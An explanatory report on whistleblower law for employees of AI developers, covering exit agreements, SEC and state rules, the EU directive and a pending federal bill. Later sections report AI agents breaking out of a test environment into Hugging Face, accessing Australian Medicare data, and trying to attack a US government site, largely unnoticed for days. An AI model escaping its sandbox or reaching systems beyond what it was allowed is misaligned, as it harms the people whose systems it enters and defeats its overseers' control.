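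In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its employees. They alleged that the company made employees give up any reward for reporting to the government and get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also said its ban on criticism had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit papers. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action against the company.

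### What AI developers use now

OpenAI announced in 2024 that its standard exit papers no longer ban criticism. It has not promised to give up confidentiality agreements, and it can still negotiate different terms with an individual, for example to settle a dispute.

Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it had also put bans on criticism in some severance agreements. It said it was removing them from its standard agreements, would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns, and would let people disclose that they had signed one. Its October 2024 safety policy repeated the promise for safety concerns. This still allows a ban on other criticism, which can be hard to separate from safety concerns. For example, a former employee who says managers rushed a safety test is criticising both the test and the managers.

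Google and Meta are public companies, so their employees can sell vested shares on the stock market. The companies still have leverage over departing staff through severance pay and unvested shares. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff in Britain for up to a year after they stopped working, on condition that they did not join a competitor. These payments are meant to keep knowledge from competitors, but anyone who remains an employee during that time also still owes the company an employee's duty of confidence.

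Meta has enforced a severance agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director whom it dismissed in 2017. In March 2025 she published a memoir about the company, which Meta said contained false accusations. Meta took her to arbitration, where an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book because she had agreed not to disparage the company. The order did not stop her publisher from selling it, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee in April. The case shows that a large AI developer will use such a clause years after it has paid the severance, although her work was not on AI models.

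xAI does not appear to have published a promise like Anthropic's. SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, reserved the right in earlier stock agreements to exclude people from its share sales if they broke company policies, according to press reports in 2024. A policy on confidentiality would give such a company grounds to exclude someone who spoke out. The power matters only while employees have no stock exchange on which to sell.

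### Jacob Coxon leaves before his shares vest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI developers were putting humanity at risk. He had worked there for four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their equity vests. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told the news site Axios he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

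Coxon gave up shares that he would have received by staying at Anthropic two more months, though the company took nothing he had already earned. Ordinary vesting can therefore delay a warning even when no contract mentions silence. An employee who waited could have both the money and the freedom to speak, but a warning about an urgent danger might then come too late.

Owning shares can also make an employee reluctant to harm the company's value. Coxon had removed that motive at Anthropic, which made his warning more credible, though his OpenAI shares still gave him a stake in the industry. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, but his resignation was an informed warning rather than a disclosure of hidden misconduct. He told the site that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to in future.

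*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. So at least one senior employee could endorse severe criticism while still working there. A junior employee, or one with confidential test results, might not feel as free.

### The SEC's rule against obstruction

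The main federal limit on these contracts is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bans obstructing reports to the agency. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, begins "No person may take any action to impede". Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who contacts the SEC can violate the rule.

The SEC's rule can apply to private companies because it covers any "person", not only publicly traded companies. Private companies also sell securities to investors and employees, and securities fraud laws apply to those sales. A federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by writing the rule so broadly, according to the National Law Review. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees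 give up whistleblower awards.

An agreement can still be unlawful even if it makes an exception for government reports. The investment firm Two Sigma required departing employees to state that they had not filed complaints, but added a clause that allowed protected disclosures. The SEC found that the clause covered only future complaints, so employees still had to reveal past ones, the National Law Review reported.

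The SEC's largest penalty under the rule, according to GAO, is the $18 million that J.P. Morgan Securities paid in January 2024 for making customers, not employees, sign restrictive agreements. The SEC brought 11 cases over obstruction in fiscal 2024, more than in any earlier year, but has since slowed down. Its May 2026 settlement with the shoe retailer Foot Locker was the first of its kind since January 2025 and the first under the current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

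Foot Locker gave severance pay to about 148 people who agreed to waive any whistleblower award. They were free to report to the SEC, and the agency knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the waiver, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). The SEC still found a violation because the company had paid people to give up a reason to report. The same reasoning would apply to the waivers that OpenAI's former employees described.

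Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement. If the SEC applied that rate to an AI company that had made 500 departing employees sign, the penalty would be $500,000, a quarter of one researcher's $2 million in shares. The company would probably care more about the publicity and an order to stop using the clause than about the fine.

The rule would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem, because it protects reports to the SEC about securities law and he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. An employee could raise a safety concern under the rule by telling the SEC that the company had lied to investors about it. It would be much harder to use the rule to report a danger that the company had disclosed honestly or never discussed with investors. Of the four agencies that GAO studied for its March 2026 report, only the SEC takes direct action against restrictive agreements.

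### Labour law and California's limits

In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right of private-sector employees to act together, ruled against severance agreements at McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital. The hospital had offered 11 dismissed employees severance if they promised not to disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The board held that offering such broad restrictions was illegal, even if nobody signed, because the restrictions could stop employees from discussing working conditions or helping the board.

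A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024, but declined to decide whether the board was right to change its general test. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had interpreted the board's ruling broadly. The board does not appear to have overruled its decision, but employers now have less reason to expect strict enforcement.

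*McLaren Macomb* would help only some AI employees. The labour law excludes supervisors and managers, who often know most about a company's decisions. It protects discussion of pay, safety at work and other conditions of employment, so a researcher who warns that a model could harm the public may have to show that the warning also concerns colleagues' working conditions.

In California, where several AI developers are based, the Silenced No More Act forbids separation agreements that prevent people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. GAO notes that an agreement banning disparagement must state this exception. The employer must also tell a departing employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days for it. OpenAI's one-week deadlines would usually have met that minimum, but a week is very little time to find a lawyer who understands shares in a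 private company.

California also restricts secrecy in settlements of lawsuits and formal complaints about harassment, discrimination or retaliation. The parties can keep the amount secret, but generally not the facts. Neither law clearly protects an employee who wants to disclose that a lawful product is dangerous.

Another California law forbids employers to require a release of claims before paying wages already due. A former employee could argue that vested equity counts as wages, and might win, but would have to risk the equity to test the argument. For this reason, some supporters of AI whistleblower bills want the bills to protect equity explicitly.

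### What companies need these terms for

Companies have several legitimate reasons for putting restrictions in exit agreements. Most do not require a general promise of silence.

| Company's reason | Narrower term | Would it work equally well? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical secrets from competitors and attackers | Confidentiality for defined technical information, with an exception for reports to government | Yes |
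| End legal disputes with the person leaving | A release of that person's own claims | Yes |
| Keep a settlement from encouraging other claims | Confidentiality for the amount paid | Mostly |
| Control who owns its shares | The same transfer rules for everyone, whatever they say about the company | Yes |
| Let colleagues speak frankly in private | Confidentiality for private conversations, with an exception for evidence of danger | Partly |
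| Prevent false accusations | A ban on statements the speaker knows to be false, alongside defamation law | Mostly |
| Prevent accurate but embarrassing criticism | None | No |

The strongest reason for buying silence is to protect technical secrets, but trade-secret law and an ordinary confidentiality agreement already do this. Such secrets need protection because a stolen AI model could be valuable to a competitor and dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and a company should not have to trust every former employee to decide which details are safe to publish. Forbidding someone to say that the company neglects safety does not protect those details any further.

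A broader clause is easier to justify as a way to protect frank discussion. Researchers may be less willing to admit doubts in a meeting if a colleague could publish them a month later. An exception for evidence of danger would weaken their privacy somewhat, because people would disagree about what counts as dangerous. Allowing such disclosures only to regulators would preserve more of that privacy, at least if a regulator had authority over the problem.

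A company can also argue that silence is a fair bargain. A departing employee who does not want to criticise the company may prefer a larger severance payment, and banning the exchange could leave that person with less. This argument is reasonable for extra money, provided that the agreement leaves the employee free to report dangers. It does not work for vested equity, because the employee has already earned it. In exchange for their silence, OpenAI's departing employees would only have kept what they already had.

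## What may an employee of an AI developer lawfully disclose today?

Even an employee who has refused to sign an exit agreement can be fired, or sued over confidential information, for warning of a danger. As of December 2026, legal protection depends mostly on where the employee works and whether the company has broken a rule. California has a statute protecting people who manage the gravest risks at AI developers. New York and Illinois protect warnings of danger in any industry, and the European Union protects reports of breaches of its AI Act. Congress has not passed a bill to protect AI employees nationwide, so their federal protection still comes mainly from securities and workplace safety statutes.

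### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models (those that need more than 10^26 calculations). It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model. This probably includes safety testers, but probably not a salesperson who comes across an alarming test result.

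These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways:

- giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
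- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Sayidali and colleagues still consider the federal bill's standard better suited to the uncertain risks of AI, and the standard in California's SB 53 would exclude a chatbot that harms its users one at a time. But they don't mention that SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An employee who learns that the company skipped a test it had promised can report this without showing that anyone might die. A more precise plan therefore gives employees more to report, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep it vague.

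Under SB 53, the employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect disclosures to reporters. It forbids contracts and policies that prevent protected reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can use the contributing-factor test, with the same burdens of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley. A judge can order the employer to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

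The larger developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must send the person who reported a monthly update, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. 3M's chief executive heard about PFOS because Kris Hansen got a meeting with him. Under SB 53, a similar warning about a catastrophic risk should reach the board even if the employee's managers would prefer not to pass it on.

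Other employees in California can use the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It covers every kind of job, but the employee must reasonably believe that someone has broken a law. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety plans of large AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not appear to contain an employee protection clause, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects private-sector employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about an employer's activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually make a good-faith effort to alert the employer before going to a public body, and they have two years to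 sue over retaliation.

Most states protect only reports of broken laws, but New York and Illinois are exceptions. Sayidali and colleagues mention New York as the exception. In Illinois, the Whistleblower Act has since January 2025 protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, whether to a supervisor or to the government. Employees there can use this act whatever protection they have under SB 315, the state's new law on frontier AI.

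The general whistleblower laws of New York and California do not require 50 casualties or a job in safety. An engineer in a developer's New York office can have more protection than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation. The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and shareholders.

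Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the worker within three months what they have done about it. The worker may also go straight to a public authority. An employer that penalises someone who has reported must prove that it had other grounds. This is easier for the worker than the American contributing-factor test, under which the worker must first produce evidence linking the penalty to the report.

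The directive covers reports of breaches, so a danger alone is not enough. But a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who finds a grave danger can often argue that the company has failed in that duty.

The directive also protects workers who disclose information to the public, including through a newspaper, if they have reported to an authority that did not act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority would be ineffective. No American statute clearly offers this protection to employees of AI developers.

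The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to submit a report and supporting files anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce a European anti-retaliation law against an American employer.

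### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its internal "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In its safety policy from the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of that policy. Such policies can cover concerns that no statute covers, but the company can usually change them. The company also investigates itself unless it hires someone else.

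An applicant can judge such a policy before taking a job only if the company publishes it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises employees of AI developers, campaigns for all developers to publish their policies, according to Gitau and colleagues. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts whether a worry is well founded, without revealing confidential information. Similar advice could have helped Hansen with the questions about PFOS.

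### The federal bill, clause by clause

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is before the U.S. Congress as S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House. Its main terms are as follows.

| Clause | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Who can report | Protect current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Subjects | Cover security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, breaches of federal law connected with AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger |
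| Kinds of danger | Cover dangers to public safety, public health or national security |
| Recipients | Protect reports to managers, colleagues with authority over the problem, regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general and Congress |
| Penalties forbidden | Ban dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment and other discrimination, including after the job ends |
| Where to claim | Send claims to the Labor Department, then allow a jury trial in federal court if there is no final decision after 180 days |
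| Proof | Require the worker to show that the report was a contributing factor |
| Remedies | Provide reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs |
| Contracts | Stop any agreement from waiving these rights or forcing the worker into arbitration first |

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker would not have to prove that anyone broke a law. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the worker need only act in good faith, but the bill also requires the worker's belief to be reasonable. It protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke into a computer to get evidence could not rely on it.

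Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before suing. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation safety law, which allows 90 days, so an engineer dismissed on 2 February would apparently have to complain by 3 May or lose the claim. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving people six years to file a claim, but that period applies only to the lawsuit. The 90-day limit is three times as long as the one under the environmental laws but half as long as the one under Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress could fix this by writing a longer limit into the bill.

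A worker who got to court would also face an unclear filing deadline. The bill bars lawsuits more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker learned the relevant facts. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever is later, but the bill does not say so. Read literally, the clause would give most people three years, because someone who is fired usually knows about it the same day. It also contains a ten-year cap, which would have no effect if the six-year limit always applied, so a court might accept the more generous reading.

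### What supporters want to change

Gitau and colleagues object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The law for federal employees protects a warning about a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the agency responded. Gitau and colleagues argue that AI employees would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the worker would need only a reasonable belief on both points. The wording is a bigger problem for a first warning, because a company that has just heard about a danger has not yet had time to respond.

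Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include an anti-impediment rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, because even an unenforceable agreement can deter an employee from reporting. Congress would have a precedent in AI law, since SB 53 already bans contracts that prevent its covered employees from reporting.

The bill provides for double back pay and damages, but does not expressly include shares in either. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If a court counted only cash, double back pay for a year out of work would be between about $480,000 and $620,000. With equity, it would be about $1.1 million. They think the present text would probably cover lost vested equity, but warn that a court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. The bill also forbids discrimination after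 employment ends, which may cover excluding a former employee from the company's share sales. Adding a sentence to the bill that mentions equity would remove the doubt about whether it is covered.

Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting some disclosures to the public, under conditions similar to those in the EU's directive. Most federal employees, including EPA scientists, already have the right to go directly to the public, although Gitau and colleagues call such a right unprecedented in the United States.

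Some of their other proposals deal with pressures particular to AI companies:

- An employer could not retaliate by withdrawing sponsorship for a worker's visa, and the worker could stay in the country while the claim was pending.
- The bill would protect reports of breaches of state AI laws. At present, someone who reported that a developer had broken only SB 53 would get no help from it.
- Retaliation could bring a fine of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, or $50 million for one with revenue of $5 billion.

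### The case against the bill

No large AI developer appears to have argued publicly against the bill. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a briefing from a law firm that represents employers, treats the bill as something to prepare for. The case for caution therefore has to rest on the bill's text and on more general objections to regulating AI.

Employers could reasonably complain that the whistleblower bill is too broad. It covers anyone who pays a worker and uses AI, so it would apply to a hospital or a bank as well as to OpenAI. When Senator Rand Paul objected to a different AI bill in September, he asked whether doctors would have to build a "kill switch" into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He wanted Congress to understand the technology before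 it imposed broad requirements. His argument is weaker against a whistleblower law, which does not regulate how anyone builds software. But a hospital might still have to defend a lawsuit because a pharmacist thought managers had ignored a fault in the prescription software.

Developers also have a security concern. An employee could take technical details to any member of Congress, and the bill does not require the employee or the member to keep them confidential. By contrast, the 2016 trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence. Congress could address this concern by requiring employees to send sensitive details through a secure channel but letting them describe the danger freely.

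The disputed wording about an appropriate response also has some merit. It gives a company a chance to fix a problem and directs the law at employers that ignore warnings. Removing it would harm employers less than they might fear, because the requirement that a danger be "specific" should already deny protection to a researcher who simply thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build.

### Why Congress has not passed it

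Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Congress record, the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's author, chairs a different committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the HELP chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill.

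In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The standalone bill already covered contractors, although they described this coverage as an improvement made by the amendment. The Senate does not have to consider an amendment that a senator submits. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists a series of amendments to the defence bill that were "ordered to lie on the table", where they wait until a senator calls them up.

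That month, whistleblower protections also appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Obernolte is also the main House sponsor of the whistleblower bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the two representatives split the draft into 11 bills and put its safety rules in a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. That act would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and undergo independent reviews. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Neither account mentions whistleblowers, so it is unclear whether their protections survived the split.

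The two proposals could strengthen each other, because an employee's report is more useful if the regulator receiving it can suspend a dangerous project. But Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. If SB 53's plan requirement disappeared, employees would also lose the right to report that a company had broken its plan. In a coalition letter from whistleblower groups, Transparency International U.S. (2025) had warned that the whistleblower bill would achieve little without meaningful AI laws for employees to report under.

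In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Paul had blocked a unanimous consent request for the kill switch bill on 16 September. Legal 500 reported that the whistleblower bill was still pending in November, so Grassley's request did not succeed. Broader talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

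Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The defence bill is the most likely remaining way to pass whistleblower protections in time, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress had yet to negotiate a final version. Nothing indicates that the bill will include the whistleblower amendment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. That version would be less likely to override SB 53.

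### An engineer and an unsafe test environment

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer helps run an isolated system where the company tests how well its models can hack. She believes a model could escape and attack other companies, though no law sets a security standard for the system. Her fear is reasonable, because in 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

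She tells her manager, then a regulator, then a reporter. The table shows whether each law would protect her if she worked where it applies.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if safety is part of her job and she reasonably fears a catastrophe | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
| California, general statute | No, because she does not suspect a broken law | No | No |
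| New York | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after she has told the company | No |
| Illinois | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes | No |
| EU directive | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act or another EU law it covers | Same | Same, and only on the further conditions for going public |
| Federal law today | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |
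| Federal bill, if passed | Doubtful for her first warning | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company responded badly | No |

In California, the manager's protection would depend on how much harm she expected. SB 53 would cover her if she had good grounds to think the model could cripple a hospital network and kill more than 50 people. If she expected it only to steal another company's test answers, she would have to find that her employer had broken a promise in its published safety plan. The federal bill might not cover her at this stage because the company has not yet failed to respond. Its clause on security lapses concerns people stealing a model, not a model escaping.

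**The regulator.** Suppose the manager does nothing for a month and she goes to the regulator. The federal bill would now fit her case well. If he had instead ordered a brief review and declared the system safe, the company could say that it had responded, and a court would have to decide whether she reasonably thought the review inadequate. The trade-secret immunity may not cover her if she discloses technical details without suspecting a violation of law, so it would be safer to describe the danger and tell the regulator which records to request.

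None of the American laws in the table would protect her for giving the reporter an interview. The company could dismiss her for it and sue her if she had revealed confidential information. It could also use the interview against her earlier claims. If it dismissed her the next day, she might show that her report to the regulator had contributed to the decision. But the company could plausibly argue, even under the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her for the leak alone. If she worked in Paris and could point to a breach of the AI Act, the regulator's failure to act in time could make the interview a protected disclosure.

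### The OpenAI executive dismissed in January 2026

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

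The timing makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it. Safety executives object to products as part of their job, so a dismissal for any reason would often come soon after an objection. SB 53 would probably not have covered her concerns unless she feared a catastrophe or believed OpenAI had broken its safety plan. If she worked in California and reasonably believed the launch would break a law protecting children, the general statute could apply. Because OpenAI acted within weeks, the state's 90-day presumption would then favour her, and the company would have to support its accusation with evidence.

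Under the federal bill, she would have had to show a reasonable belief that the launch posed a substantial and specific danger and that OpenAI had not responded appropriately. She would not have needed to identify a broken law. The company would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for discrimination anyway.

No court appears to have ruled on either account. In a lawsuit, discovery could show when the discrimination complaint arose, who decided to fire her, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. It would support the company's account if the male employee complained before she objected to the launch, and hers if managers sought out the complaint afterwards.

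## How do AI developers' secrets differ from those of tobacco and chemical companies?

Tobacco and chemical companies hid evidence about products that were already making people ill. Like them, AI developers test their own products, show the results to few people and lose money if a bad result delays a launch. But many of their employees worry most about losing control of a very capable model, a future danger that may never arise. Publishing some of the developers' secrets would also do harm.

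### Lawsuits without an injury

Minnesota could sue the cigarette makers because it had paid smokers' medical bills for years. When a researcher fears that a future model will escape human control, the model has not yet injured anyone, so no plaintiff can demand the test results in discovery. An employee's warning may therefore be the only one, and it will be harder to prove.

Other AI harms have already happened. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT, and a company could sue if an AI agent broke into its computers. These plaintiffs can ask for documents much as smokers did.

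A dispute about money can also make a developer's internal records public. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its origins as a charity. The evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, and the diaries of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as Gold and Delouya reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026). Former board members testified about firing Sam Altman in 2023, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Most press coverage concerned money and control of the company, the subjects of the lawsuit, rather than safety tests.

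On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* noted that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. His lawsuit still made company papers public, as Rose Cipollone's did in the 1980s, but few plaintiffs have as much money as Musk to pursue a case.

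### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Two academics found a fluorochemical in human blood in the 1970s without seeing any of 3M's files. Outsiders can likewise test an AI model that a company sells, but not one it keeps internal. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI attributed much of the activity to "a highly capable, internal-only research model".

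Much of the evidence about why the models did this was in their chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, examine the logs. METR hired an outside specialist, Ryan Greenblatt, to help interpret them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Any toxicologist can read a rat study, but a few pages of leaked logs could mislead a reader who cannot see the rest or rerun the test.

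An AI developer can have evidence of a hazard in its logs without knowing it, because its staff may not have read them, whereas managers at 3M had read the animal studies. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that staff sometimes struggle to monitor the data from its many simultaneous tests, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*.

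### How the 2026 incidents became public

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agent was responsible, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Reuters's sources said this announcement led OpenAI to discover its role. OpenAI employees found the evidence in system logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, and the company admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

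Hugging Face, the victim, exposed the break-in, but insiders later supplied facts it could not have known. Months before the attack, two employees had emailed OpenAI executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) saw the messages, so their report, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, is stronger evidence than the employees' recollections alone. The emails do not show that anyone foresaw this particular attack. OpenAI said it took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

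*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats, which says that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered questions from Casar on 31 August. Congress needed an insider to learn of them, even though it had already questioned the company.

On 18 June, another OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The prime minister announced the breach later that month. Nothing suggests that an employee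 prompted either step.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. The delay lasted weeks, whereas DuPont withheld its findings on pregnant workers for almost twenty years. But an AI agent can break into many systems in a few days, so the people it affects need to know much sooner.

In late September, citing people familiar with the situation, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's agents had also used American government websites, according to CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports*. OpenAI described most of the activity as routine research. Transluce, an outside laboratory, found that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried a crude attack on an Education Department site, which failed, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты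 OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

In all these cases an agent had accessed somebody else's computers, so an outsider could have noticed. An alarming result in a sealed test leaves no trace on outsiders' computers, and nobody outside the companies knows how many such results there have been.

### Secrets that could do harm

Publishing 3M's animal studies would not have made PFOS more poisonous, but releasing an AI model's weights could make the model more dangerous. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

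Some companies publish their AI models' weights and argue that this makes people safer. Nvidia pointed out that defenders had used a Chinese model with public weights to contain the attack on Hugging Face, as Lau and colleagues report. That is a reasonable argument for publishing some models, but it does not justify an employee deciding on their own to release a dangerous one.

Details of an unfixed security flaw can also help attackers, so researchers usually report it privately first. This works only if the company responds. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI how it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's security chief called the lengths Hacktron had gone to "pretty sad", though he later apologised and OpenAI paid $6,500. Another researcher told Frenkel and colleagues that his report on a different flaw sat untouched until he contacted friends at OpenAI.

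| Secret | Possible harm from publishing it | What an employee could disclose instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Criminals run the model without safeguards | What the model did in safety tests |
| An unfixed security flaw | Attackers use it | To a regulator, how long the company has known |
| A model's design | Competitors copy it, including its dangers | Whether people can still follow the model's reasoning |
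| A model's answers in weapons tests | Readers follow the instructions | The model's score |
| Staff warnings and managers' replies | Embarrassment | The exchange, without technical details |

Of AI developers' secrets, model designs are the hardest to separate from evidence of danger. OpenAI changed its design so that a model can think for longer before it writes each piece of its chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. This seems to make models more capable, but it may also make it harder for people to see what the models are planning. The tobacco industry had a similar overlap, since its use of ammonia was both part of a recipe and evidence that companies were strengthening the effect of nicotine.

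### Dismissals after leak investigations

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

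In a podcast interview that June, he added that OpenAI had warned him for sending its board a memo about weak security, and later cited the memo when it fired him. The company said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. The brainstorming document does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was harmless.

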